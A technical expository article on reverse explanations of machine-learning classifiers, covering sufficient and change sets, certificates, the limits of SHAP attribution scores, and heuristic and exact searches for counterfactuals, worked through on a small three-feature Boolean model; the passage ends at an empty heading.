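# Reverse Explanations of Machine-Learning Models: Counter-Explanations and Certificates

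## What a reverse explanation asks

Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of methods for explaining the outputs of machine-learning models. Most of these methods start with one output and identify what produced it. If a bank's model has refused a loan, the method returns either a score for every entry on the application form, as the widely used tool SHAP does, or a short list of the entries that determined the refusal. A reverse explanation identifies what would have overturned the refusal, what would have ensured approval, or which suspected reasons the applicant can rule out. "Reverse explanation" is a descriptive label, not an established term. The research appears under contrastive and counterfactual explanation, formal explainability, certificates, and neural-network verification.

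A classifier is a function that gives every input one class from a finite set, such as "approve" or "refuse". An input consists of features, each with its own set of possible values. An instance is an input together with the class the classifier gives it, which is called the prediction. All the questions below concern the classifier as a finished mathematical function, regardless of whether its predictions are good.

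The forward question is why the classifier gave this output. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again*, add a "Why not?" question to this "Why?", drawing on Tim Miller's observation that people who want an explanation usually ask why one event happened instead of another. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) phrases the second question as why the input did not receive a different class, and Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, phrase it as "what must change to flip it?"

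"Why not?" covers at least three different requests. An applicant may want to know what would change the output: perhaps some other income, with the rest of the form as it stands, would have led to an approval. She may want to know what would guarantee another output, which is a good deal stronger, because the approval then has to survive whatever she writes in the boxes that the guarantee leaves open. Or she may suspect her postcode and want to know whether she can exclude it. If no postcode at all would have turned the refusal into an approval while everything else stayed the same, then a change of postcode alone is off the list. (The postcode might still matter in combination with something else. That is a further claim, and a harder one to exclude.)

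### Sufficient sets and change sets

Let $N = \{1, \dots, n\}$ be the set of features, $f$ the classifier, $v$ the input being explained and $S$ a subset of $N$. The notation $x_S = v_S$ means that an input $x$ agrees with $v$ on every feature in $S$. The domain $D$ is the set of inputs that a claim is about. It may contain every combination of feature values or only a small region around $v$.

$S$ is a sufficient set if all inputs that agree with $v$ on $S$ get the same output as $v$:

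$$\forall x \in D:\quad x_S = v_S \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = f(v).$$

$S$ is a change set if some input that differs from $v$ only on $S$ gets another output:

$$\exists x \in D:\quad x_{N \setminus S} = v_{N \setminus S} \;\wedge\; f(x) \neq f(v).$$

An $x$ that makes the second formula true is a witness for the change set. An $x$ that agrees with $v$ on $S$ but gets a different output makes the first formula false, so it is a counterexample to the claim that $S$ suffices. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) extends both definitions from classes to numerical outputs by treating two outputs as the same when they lie within a chosen tolerance.

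Under these two formulas, $S$ is sufficient exactly when $N \setminus S$ is not a change set. $S$ fails to be sufficient exactly when some input agrees with $v$ on $S$ but gets a different output. Such an input differs from $v$ only on features outside $S$, so its existence is also what makes $N \setminus S$ a change set. Checking whether $S$ is sufficient therefore also determines whether $N \setminus S$ is a change set.

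The set of all features is always sufficient, since only $v$ agrees with $v$ everywhere, and it is also a change set unless $f$ is constant on the domain. Any superset of a sufficient set is also sufficient, and the same holds for change sets. Because large sets qualify so easily, the useful ones are minimal, meaning that no proper subset qualifies. A minimal sufficient set is called an abductive explanation (AXp), a prime-implicant explanation or a sufficient reason, and a minimal change set is called a contrastive explanation (CXp).

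The same prediction can have one minimal set with two members and another with seven, so a minimal set is not always the smallest. Bassan and colleagues distinguish the two notions partly because a smallest set can be harder to find. For a decision tree, an algorithm can find some minimal sufficient set in polynomial time, but finding a smallest one is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known.

### A model with eight inputs

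A small model from *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) illustrates all of this. It has three yes-or-no features and outputs 1 if ($x_1$ AND $x_2$) OR $x_3$, and 0 otherwise. The input to explain is (1,0,0), with output 0.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 (the instance) |
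| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

To test a set, pick out the rows that agree with (1,0,0) on it and see whether their outputs are all 0. For {2,3} these are the rows (0,0,0) and (1,0,0). Both give 0, so {2,3} is sufficient. For {1,3} they are (1,0,0) and (1,1,0), which give 0 and 1, so {1,3} is not sufficient. The row (1,1,0) is the counterexample. It differs from the instance only in feature 2, so it is at the same time the witness that {2} is a change set. Here is the same test for all eight subsets, with the domain taken as all eight inputs:

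| Features held fixed | Outputs of the agreeing inputs | Sufficient? | Features left free | Change set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | three 0s, five 1s | no | {1,2,3} | yes |
| {1} | one 0, three 1s | no | {2,3} | yes |
| {2} | two 0s, two 1s | no | {1,3} | yes |
| {3} | three 0s, one 1 | no | {1,2} | yes |
| {1,2} | one 0, one 1 | no | {3} | yes, minimal |
| {1,3} | one 0, one 1 | no | {2} | yes, minimal |
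| {2,3} | two 0s | yes, minimal | {1} | no |
| {1,2,3} | one 0 | yes | none | no |

The only minimal sufficient set is {2,3}. The minimal change sets are {2}, with witness (1,1,0), and {3}, with witness (1,0,1). A duality theorem guarantees that {2,3} shares a member with each of them. Feature 1 appears in none of these sets because the value of $x_1$ makes no difference to the formula when $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both 0.

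### From a possible change to a guaranteed one

A witness is a single input, and it carries no promise about its neighbours. Setting $x_2$ to 1 turns (1,0,0) into (1,1,0) and the output into 1. If $x_1$ slips to 0 at the same moment, the input is (0,1,0) and the output is 0 again. Someone who wants a guarantee needs a condition that covers a whole family of inputs. In symbols, with $y$ a witness for the change set $S$ and $T$ a set of further features that keep their present values:

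$$\forall x \in D:\quad x_S = y_S \;\wedge\; x_T = v_T \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \neq f(v).$$

The small model has two such guarantees. Setting $x_2$ to 1 and keeping $x_1$ at 1 gives output 1 whatever $x_3$ is. Setting $x_3$ to 1 gives output 1 whatever the other two are. Feature 1 is missing from every minimal set for the output 0, but the first guarantee depends on it. So a feature that appears in no explanation of one prediction can still affect the model's output.

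Ignatiev and colleagues (2026) prove that the features to change are the same under both questions. Any change set with a witness can be extended to a guarantee by freezing every other feature, but that guarantee covers only the witness itself, so it matters how few features $T$ needs. For 3,755 predictions by tree ensembles (models that add up the votes or scores of many decision trees) on 21 tabular datasets, the explanations changed 2.0 features on average and held another 8.2 in place, which made a guaranteed answer about five times as long as an answer to "what would change it?" Below, "counter-explanation" means either a minimal change set with its witness or a condition sufficient for a different outcome.

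### One input refutes, no single input excludes

Proposed explanations often take the form of a rule that should hold for every input meeting its conditions, so a single input that the model classifies differently refutes it. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, give an example from a tree ensemble that sorts animals into classes. The model classified a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchor, a program that looks for explanatory rules by exploring inputs near the instance, explained this with four conditions (no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins). A toad meets all four, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. A rule that holds for every combination of feature values needed six conditions (no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs, a tail).

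Counterexamples like the toad were common. On two of the five datasets in that study, more than 99% of Anchor's explanations had a counterexample somewhere in the input space, and on two others more than 80% did. *The Query Complexity of Certification* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) points out that Anchor's designers proposed an approximate notion, a set of features that mostly fixes the output under some distribution of inputs. These old percentages therefore measure how far the rules fall short of a universal standard that Anchor was not designed to meet, and some of the counterexamples may be animals that could not exist. But the toad was in the dataset, and a user who reads "no hair, no milk, no teeth, no fins, therefore reptile" will probably take it as a universal claim.

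Exclusion is different because it requires checking every input the proposed change allows. To refute the claim that changing feature 1 alone would have altered the small model's output, it is enough to check (0,0,0), the only input that differs from (1,0,0) in just that feature. If thirty yes-or-no features were free to vary, there would be more than a billion inputs to check. Someone who can only feed inputs to the model and read its outputs would, in general, have to try them all, because the last untried input could be the exception.

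The way out is to reason about the model's inner structure. The usual method translates the classifier into logical or arithmetic constraints, adds the requirement that the features in $S$ keep their present values and that the output differs from $f(v)$, and passes the result to a reasoner: a program that either finds an input with the stated properties or proves that none exists. The main kinds are:

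- SAT solvers, for formulas built from true-or-false variables
- MaxSAT solvers, which also maximise a weighted count of satisfied conditions
- SMT solvers, which add arithmetic
- MILP solvers, for linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers
- verifiers built specially for neural networks

If the reasoner returns an input, that input shows that $S$ is not sufficient and that the features outside $S$ are a change set. If it proves that no such input exists, $S$ is sufficient and the features outside it are not a change set.

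A returned input is easier to trust than an answer of "none exists." Anyone can check the input by running it through the network, as *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) points out, whereas "none exists" requires a proof. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) traces this difference to the fact that neural network verification is NP-complete. Every "yes" therefore has a short proof, namely the input, but a method that gave equally short proofs for every "no" would establish that NP = coNP. Whether that equality holds is a major open problem in complexity theory, and such a method may well not exist, though individual "no" answers can still have short proofs.

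Ruling out other explanations by eye can go wrong even on tiny models. The 2020 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues uses a decision tree that predicts whether a user will read or skip an item. The tree predicts "skips" for anything long, and "reads" for a short item if its thread is new or its author is known. For a short item by a known author in a new thread, the paper correctly gives length and thread as a minimal sufficient set, but adds that inspecting the tree shows it to be the only one. Length and author also suffice, since the tree predicts "reads" for every short item by a known author, whichever thread it belongs to. It was easy to confirm that one set suffices, but ruling out any other minimal set required not overlooking one. The error doesn't affect the paper's theorems, and the duality theorem in fact implies the second set.

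### What counts as a certificate

Complexity theory has long used the term "certificate" for a part of the input that determines the output. In *Certification complexity of Boolean functions* (Kayal, Laplante and colleagues, 2026), a certificate for an input is a partial assignment that keeps some of the input's bits and leaves the others blank, such that every way of filling the blanks gives the same value. For the small model and the input (1,0,0), one certificate is (∗,0,0), which is the sufficient set {2,3} in other notation. The certificate complexity of a function at an input is the number of filled-in bits in its smallest certificate, which is two here. A group of bits is called a sensitive block if flipping all of them at once changes the function's value. For yes-or-no features, the minimal change sets are exactly the minimal sensitive blocks, because a witness that left one of the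 bits unflipped would show that a smaller set was enough.

Blanc and colleagues introduce certificates as perhaps the simplest answer to why a function gives the output it does, and *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (2021) also uses the word for explanations of a model's predictions. In complexity theory, the function is known and the difficulty is in reading bits of an unknown input, so a certificate saves work for someone who already knows what the function does. When we explain a model, we know the input but don't understand the function. A list of twelve features that supposedly fixes a large network's output may be correct, but nobody can tell by looking at the list. Blanc and colleagues show that if the function is a black box and every input has a certificate of at most $k$ bits, finding one takes on the order of $2^k$ queries or more for arbitrary functions.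 It takes far fewer for monotone functions, those in which switching a bit from 0 to 1 never lowers the output.

People who verify neural networks use "certificate" for something that fills this gap. Verifiers are complicated programs tuned for speed, and *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes proof certificates, which a verifier outputs with its verdict and which a separate, much simpler program can check. From here on, "certificate" covers both uses and means a checkable object that establishes a claim about all inputs in a stated domain. For a model with eight inputs, the set {2,3} and the truth table are enough, while a large network requires the set and a proof.

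The stated domain is part of the claim. Kayal and colleagues allow functions that are defined on only some bit strings, and require a certificate to hold only for those strings. Suppose that in the small model $x_1$ and $x_2$ can never both be 1, because they stand for two boxes on a form and an applicant may tick only one. This excludes the inputs (1,1,0) and (1,1,1), and every remaining input with $x_3 = 0$ has output 0. Now {3} alone is sufficient, and {2} is no longer a change set because its only witness has been excluded. A smaller domain makes sufficiency easier to prove and witnesses harder to find, so a certificate for one domain may not hold on a larger one.

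Some certificates tolerate exceptions and should be labelled as such. In the definition that Blanc and colleagues take from the work on Anchor, a set is an ε-error certificate if, among inputs that agree with the instance on that set, at most a share ε get a different output. With all eight inputs equally likely, {3} is a certificate with error one quarter, because three of the four inputs with $x_3 = 0$ have output 0. Fixing feature 1 as well raises the error to one half, whereas fixing more features never invalidates an exact certificate. Bassan and colleagues describe this possible rise in error as a main reason why even minimal sets become hard to compute once a definition allows exceptions.

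Forward and reverse explanations answer different questions, but the same set of features can serve in both. Papers tend to associate sufficient sets with forward explanation, and change sets and certificates with reverse explanation. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), for example, assigns "why this prediction?" to sufficient sets and "what would have to change?" to change sets. In the small model, however, {2,3} is both a sufficient set and a certificate. It explains why the model outputs 0 on (1,0,0), since $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both 0, and it certifies that no change to feature 1 alone could have made the output 1.

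## How certificates differ from attribution scores

In the small model, the certificate {2,3} shows that changing feature 1 alone cannot change the output, yet SHAP gives that feature a score of 1/12 for the same prediction. Both results are correct, since an attribution score averages over many inputs, most of them unlike the instance. People make mistakes when they use that average to decide what would have changed the output.

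### The SHAP calculation

SHAP takes its formula from game theory. In the early 1950s L. S. Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a game among its players. The game has a value function $w$, which gives a number to every set of players, and player $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(w(S \cup \{i\}) - w(S)\bigr).$$

The fraction is the share of all orderings of the $n$ players in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. So if the players arrive one at a time in random order, $\phi_i$ is the average amount that $i$ adds on arrival. In SHAP the players are the features. The value of a set, as Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, define it, is the model's average output once the features in the set have their present values:

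$$w(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(x) \mid x_S = v_S\,].$$

With all eight inputs equally likely, the small model has these averages for the instance (1,0,0):

| Features held fixed | Average output |
|---|---|
| none | 5/8 |
| {1} | 3/4 |
| {2} | 1/2 |
| {3} | 1/4 |
| {1,2} | 1/2 |
| {1,3} | 1/2 |
| {2,3} | 0 |
| {1,2,3} | 0 |

A feature that arrives first or last has weight 1/3, and one that arrives after exactly one particular other feature has weight 1/6. The differences and the resulting scores are:

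| Feature | Arrives first | Arrives second | Arrives last | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1/8 | 0 after feature 2, +1/4 after feature 3 | 0 | 1/12 |
| 2 | −1/8 | −1/4 after feature 1, −1/4 after feature 3 | −1/2 | −7/24 |
| 3 | −3/8 | −1/4 after feature 1, −1/2 after feature 2 | −1/2 | −5/12 |

The sum for feature 1, for example, is $\tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac18 + \tfrac16 \cdot \tfrac14 = \tfrac1{12}$. The three scores add up to −5/8, the output on the instance (0) minus the average output (5/8). SHAP scores always add up to this difference.

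A feature is relevant to a prediction if it occurs in at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. The only minimal sufficient set here is {2,3}, so feature 1 is irrelevant, but its attribution score is not zero.

### What an exact score excludes

Suppose that changing feature $i$ never changes a function's output. If the features are independent, fixing $i$ leaves every average in the formula unchanged, so every difference is zero and so is the score. With independent features, a non-zero exact score therefore proves that the output depends on the feature somewhere in the input space. In the small model, the pair that shows this dependence is (0,1,0) and (1,1,0), which differ only in feature 1 and get different outputs. Neither of them is the instance, and the score of 1/12 doesn't identify the pair.

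Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) distinguish two versions of the value function in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. The conditional version averages over inputs that match the instance on the fixed features, preserving the correlations in the data. The interventional version, which people mostly use in practice, draws the remaining features from the whole population regardless of the fixed ones. Take a model that outputs $x_2$ and ignores $x_1$, in a population where the two yes-or-no features always agree and each value is equally common. For the input (1,1), the conditional version gives both features a score of 1/4, because learning that $x_1 = 1$ also reveals $x_2$. The interventional version gives 0 and 1/2. When features are correlated, a non-zero score therefore shows that the model depends on a feature only if the score uses the interventional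 version. However, this version evaluates the model on combinations such as (1,0) that never occur in the population, so the dependence it detects may exist only among such inputs.

A zero score supports no matching inference. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, give a family of two-feature models of which this is one:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
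|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 (the instance) |

Holding $x_1$ at 1 fixes the output at 1, so {1} is the only minimal sufficient set and feature 2 is irrelevant. But fixing feature 1 first raises the average output from 0 to 1, while fixing it after feature 2 lowers the average from 2 to 1. These two contributions cancel, so feature 1 scores 0, while feature 2 scores 1. The scores come out this way because of the values −5 and 3, which the model outputs only when $x_1 = 0$. Those inputs have no bearing on why the model outputs 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. *The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) identifies this as the general mechanism, since a model's designer can adjust the outputs in such regions until the scores come out as desired.

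The 2024 paper also gives examples in which all inputs and outputs are 0 or 1. These answer the objection that −5, 3 and 1 are arbitrary numbers and that a classifier's classes are usually just names. For every $n \geq 3$, some function of $n$ features has an instance in which an irrelevant feature has a non-zero score. For every odd $n \geq 3$, some function has an instance in which a relevant feature scores zero, and for every even $n \geq 4$, some function has an instance in which both happen. For every $n \geq 4$, there is also a function with an instance in which an irrelevant feature has the largest score in absolute value.

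A small example shows that a relevant feature can have a score of zero. Suppose the output is $x_1$ OR $x_3$ when $x_2 = 1$, and $x_3$ AND NOT $x_1$ when $x_2 = 0$. The instance (1,1,1) has output 1, and its minimal sufficient sets are {1,2} and {2,3}. Feature 1 contributes 1/4 when it is added after only feature 2, −1/4 when it is added after only feature 3, and 0 otherwise, so its score is exactly 0. Feature 3 has the same role in the sufficient sets but scores 1/8. An applicant who dismissed feature 1 because of its score would miss that changing features 1 and 3 together turns the output to 0, although neither change does so alone.

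Létoffé and colleagues show that the failures also occur in regression models with real-valued inputs. These include models whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input, and models that can be differentiated any number of times, so smoothness does not prevent the failures. However, all of these models are built by hand, and the proofs establish that bad cases exist for every size of model without estimating how often training produces one.

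### What a user can infer from scores

A rare failure would be tolerable if scores were usually a good guide. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, treat the user as someone who runs a hypothesis test. The user wants to know which of two behaviours a model has when feature $j$ moves within a distance $\delta$ of its present value, and must decide from the attribution scores alone. The test's specificity is the probability that the user keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that the user rejects it when the second is true. Both are worst cases over all models that fit the hypothesis in question. Someone who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets one half on each, and any other form of guessing also gives a total of 1. The main theorem is that no test based on the scores does better:

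$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the average output over some baseline distribution. It is linear if, for any model that is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's rate of change along a straight line from a baseline input to the instance.

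There are also two assumptions. The first is that the feature varies continuously around its present value and the baseline puts some weight outside the interval the user is asking about. According to the paper, discrete features with more than a few values would also work, but a yes-or-no feature, like the one in the small model, has too few values. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any candidate behaviour inside the interval with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of modest size built from the common ReLU unit meet this assumption.

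A model with a single feature is enough to see why the theorem holds. Completeness requires the score to equal the model's output minus its average output. Whether the model's curve rises or falls near the present value, raising or lowering the curve far from that value can shift the average enough to produce any score. A rising model and a falling model can therefore receive the same score. Bilodeau and colleagues show that there are always two models that share a score and differ in exactly the respect the user is testing, which goes beyond the loss of information expected of any summary.

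The theorem covers two common uses of attribution. In recourse, a loan applicant wants to know whether raising or lowering a feature would, on average, increase the model's output. In a check for spurious features, a hospital wants to know whether the output stays the same when the pixels of an X-ray's watermark change, or moves by at least $\varepsilon$. People do draw such conclusions from attribution scores. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues quote researchers who analyzed clinical trials and took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the measured outcome.

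Worst-case theorems can be misleading about ordinary practice, so the paper also examines how often scores mislead in simple models and in experiments. It proves that for one-feature models of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of the model's slope at least a quarter of the time. The experiments used five tabular and three image datasets, with ten trained networks per dataset and twenty test inputs per network. The researchers moved one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range in either direction and compared the model's response with the prediction from the scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all cases. Plain gradients and two other local methods, SmoothGrad and LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

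The negative result applies to a family of methods, so the questions may still be answerable in other ways. For small enough movements, the gradient is provably reliable because it is by definition the local rate of change. For larger movements, the paper recommends evaluating the model many times. In its example of ten watermark pixels and a model whose output changes no faster than its input, about 20,000 evaluations detect more than 90% of real sensitivities without false alarms. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result: scores for single features fail even on extremely simple functions with one group of correlated features, while scores for groups of features can succeed on those functions.

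### How much an explanation reveals about the model

Günther and colleagues ask more generally whether a user knows more about the model after receiving an explanation, which can be a rule or a counterfactual as well as a score. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the class of functions that the model might be, given what the user already knows. The prediction on the instance narrows $\mathcal{F}$ to the functions that give the same output there. The explanation narrows it further, to the functions for which the same explanation would be valid. The explanation is informative if this second narrowing lowers the Rademacher complexity of the class, which measures how well its best-fitting member can match random labels on $n$ random inputs. The definition deliberately requires more than excluding a few functions, because the remaining class could be as flexible as before.

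The verdict depends heavily on what the user knew at the start. Someone who knows that the small model is a true-or-false function of three features, with output 0 on (1,0,0), has 128 candidates. Only one of them has the scores 1/12, −7/24 and −5/12, so in this tiny class the exact scores determine the entire truth table. (Hardly anyone reads SHAP scores by solving for the truth table, of course.)

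At the other extreme, SHAP scores are not informative for any model or instance when the class is decision trees of unlimited depth over continuous features. The scores depend only on the average output and on the outputs at inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the instance, which randomly drawn inputs almost never do. A deep tree can therefore match any labels on a random sample without changing the scores, because its leaves can be small enough to avoid the inputs that affect them while the tree keeps the required average. If the user knows that the tree has at most some fixed depth, the scores become informative for large enough samples, because such a tree cannot match arbitrary labels on them.

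Reverse explanations are not automatically informative. A bare witness, meaning some input with a different class, is not informative about unlimited trees or arbitrary continuous functions, because functions that flexible can always fit one more point. The nearest input with a different class is informative even there, since it implies that every closer input has the same class as the instance. A rule that holds without exception on a region of positive probability is also informative. The set {2,3} with its present values is such a rule, and it covers a quarter of the small model's inputs. With continuous features, however, a sufficient set that holds some of them at exact values covers a region of probability zero, and the theorem doesn't apply until the rule allows a range for each value. In these results, the informative explanations are the ones that establish something about all the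 inputs in a region that has some size.

One objection to this approach is that a local explanation is meant to account for one decision, not to reveal the function. Günther and colleagues reply that every practical method computes its explanation by probing the function at other inputs, so the explanation necessarily constrains what the function does there. They add that they are judging explanation algorithms, not single explanations. I think the reply succeeds against the claim that SHAP gives insight into complex black boxes.

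 It has less force against a user who wants only an accurate number for one prediction.

### What the score does measure

The case for SHAP is stronger than the list of failures suggests, because its score of 1/12 for feature 1 is accurate. Setting $x_1$ to 1 raises the small model's average output from 5/8 to 3/4, or from 1/4 to 1/2 if $x_3 = 0$ is already fixed. Feature 1 never lowers the average, whatever order the features are fixed in. The score correctly shows that $x_1 = 1$ favours output 1, even though the model output 0.

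Minimal sufficient sets cannot express that having $x_1 = 1$ is an asset, which can matter to the person affected. An applicant at (1,0,0) can change the decision by changing feature 2 alone, but an applicant at (0,0,0) would have to change either feature 3 or both features 1 and 2. A method that reports feature 1 as irrelevant conceals this advantage.

Interventional SHAP is exactly right for models that are sums of one-feature functions, because each feature's score is its own function's value minus that function's average. Létoffé and colleagues define "misleading" scores as those that fail to match relevance, a standard that SHAP's value function was not built to meet.

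The disagreement is therefore about what SHAP scores should be used for. They measure how far each value moves the output from the population average, but they are the wrong quantity for ruling out a feature as a way to change the decision, however precisely they are computed. The clinical-trial analysis drew a conclusion of this kind, so the critics' examples matter even if one accepts the whole defence.

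### Changing the value function

Shapley's formula works with any value function, so one can keep the formula and replace the average output. Both the 2025 and the 2026 papers by Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé propose a game that pays 1 exactly when a set is sufficient:

$$w_a(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ is a sufficient set,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the small model, only the sufficient sets {2,3} and {1,2,3} have value 1. Feature 2 makes a set sufficient when it joins {3}, with weight 1/6, or {1,3}, with weight 1/3, so it scores 1/2. Feature 3 scores 1/2 by the same reasoning, and feature 1 scores 0. In the three-feature function where feature 1 is relevant but has a SHAP score of 0, the new scores for features 1, 2 and 3 are 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6.

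Under this game, an exact score of zero does prove irrelevance. Adding a feature to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, so no contribution is negative and contributions can't cancel. A relevant feature belongs to some minimal sufficient set, and removing it makes that set insufficient, so the feature has at least one positive contribution. Conversely, if adding a feature turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one, some minimal sufficient set inside the enlarged set must contain that feature, so it is relevant. The scores also don't depend on which numbers stand for the classes. However, they no longer show direction, such as the fact that $x_1 = 1$ favours output 1.

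These scores are also hard to compute. Each evaluation of $w_a$ requires deciding whether a set is sufficient, and Létoffé and colleagues (2026) know of no polynomial-time algorithm for the exact scores. Their tool, nuSHAP, samples random orderings of the features and averages the contributions, so a relevant feature can receive an estimate of zero if no sampled ordering reveals its role.

The researchers compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on ten tabular datasets and on images of handwritten digits, scoring the overlap among the top five features from 0 to 1. They conclude that the rankings are essentially uncorrelated, but their results are more mixed. The average overlap was 0.84 on a dataset with four features and 0.70 on one with six, but 0.05 on one with 85 and 0.0 on the images. Some overlap is hard to avoid when there are only four features to rank. The comparison shows that the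 choice of value function greatly changes the ranking on larger problems, but it can't show which ranking serves users better.

For complex models, nuSHAP is also limited to testing sufficiency against a sample of inputs. Marques-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the results are then accurate for the data but not necessarily for the model. The scores for the two can differ greatly. Suppose the sample from the small model contains only the instance (1,0,0) and the input (0,0,1), which has output 1. Fixing either feature 1 or feature 3 excludes the second input, so each is sufficient alone on this sample. The new scores are 1/2, 0 and 1/2. Feature 1 has a score of 1/2 although it is irrelevant, and feature 2 has a score of 0 although it belongs to every sufficient set of the real model. Adding the witnesses (1,1,0) and (1,0,1) to the sample restores the correct scores, because each differs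 from the instance in one feature, which every sufficient set must then include.

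## How to search for a counter-explanation

In the last example, the witnesses (1,1,0) and (1,0,1) were enough to correct the scores, and they were easy to find because the model has only eight possible inputs. With forty numerical features, finding a witness takes a search. The fastest programs propose one point in another class, while slower ones also prove something about points they haven't tested.

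### Heuristic search for one point

Researchers call a nearby input with a different class a counterfactual. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, treat the search for one as an optimisation problem. Let $g$ be the model's numerical score for the desired class, $t$ the score to aim for, $v$ the instance and $d$ a distance. The program looks for the input $x$ that minimises

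$$\lambda\,\bigl(g(x) - t\bigr)^2 + d(x, v).$$

The squared term pulls $x$ towards the desired class, and the distance term keeps it near the instance. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between them, and a bad choice can make the search fail even on a simple problem. For example, suppose a model has one feature between 0 and 1, uses that feature as its score, $g(x) = x$, and approves anything above 1/2. For an instance at 0 and a target of 1, $\lambda = 1/2$ puts the minimum at 0, so the search returns the original instance. With $\lambda = 2$, the minimum is at 3/4, which is approved but well past the boundary. Implementations therefore try several weights.

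Growing Spheres, a method from *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2017), needs only the model's outputs. It samples points in all directions around the instance, moving outwards until the model assigns one of them a different class. That point usually differs from the instance in every feature, so the method then resets as many features as possible to the instance's values while keeping the new class.

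DiCE, by Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, looks for several counterfactuals at once, because an applicant who can't raise her income may be able to repay a debt. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) gives its objective for $k$ points $c_1, \dots, c_k$, which in the present notation is to minimise

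$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{loss}\bigl(g(c_i), t\bigr) + \frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(c_i, v) - \lambda_2\,\text{diversity}(c_1, \dots, c_k).$$

The diversity term is a determinant built from the distances between the points, and it drops to zero when two of them coincide.

A point that these methods return is easy to check, but a failed search does not prove that no counter-explanation exists. Suppose the small model's instance is (0,0,0) and the applicant cannot change $x_3$. A program that changes one feature at a time, and keeps a change only if the output improves, tries (1,0,0) and (0,1,0), gets 0 both times and stops. It never reaches (1,1,0), which has output 1. Random sampling can also fail. If the inputs with another class fill a millionth of the sampled volume, 2,000 random points will miss all of them about 99.8% of the time.

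Searches also fail on real data. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) reports the share of DiCE's counterfactuals that were valid in five settings per dataset. The share never fell below 96% on one income dataset and two credit datasets, but it ranged from 68% to 99% on hospital triage. These figures measure how well the search worked, so they don't show that any patient lacked a counterfactual.

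### Exact search by deletion

An exact search uses a reasoner. The simplest version starts with every feature free to change and tests the features one at a time. For each feature, the reasoner checks whether some input still gets another class if this feature also returns to its present value. If the reasoner finds such an input, the search removes the feature from the change set and keeps the input as the new witness. If it proves that none exists, the feature stays in the set.

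For the small model and the instance (1,0,0), a pass in the order 1, 2, 3 might go like this:

| Feature tested | Features held fixed | Reasoner's answer | Change set afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {1} | (1,1,1) | {2,3} |
| 2 | {1,2} | (1,0,1) | {3} |
| 3 | {1,2,3} | none exists | {3} |

The result is the minimal change set {3} with the witness (1,0,1). The order 3, 2, 1 leads to the other one:

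| Feature tested | Features held fixed | Reasoner's answer | Change set afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | {3} | (1,1,0) | {1,2} |
| 2 | {2,3} | none exists | {1,2} |
| 1 | {1,3} | (1,1,0) | {2} |

The program needs only one pass over the features. If it cannot remove a feature while the set is large, it cannot remove that feature later either, because any superset of a change set is also a change set. The "none exists" answers therefore prove that the final set is minimal.

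A different order might still have produced a final set with fewer features. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) studies models given as Boolean formulas over $n$ yes-or-no features. Finding a minimal change set for these models is NP-hard, but it can be done with $n$ calls to a SAT solver. This bound does not extend to finding a change with the fewest features or to finding the nearest counterfactual.

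### The nearest counterfactual

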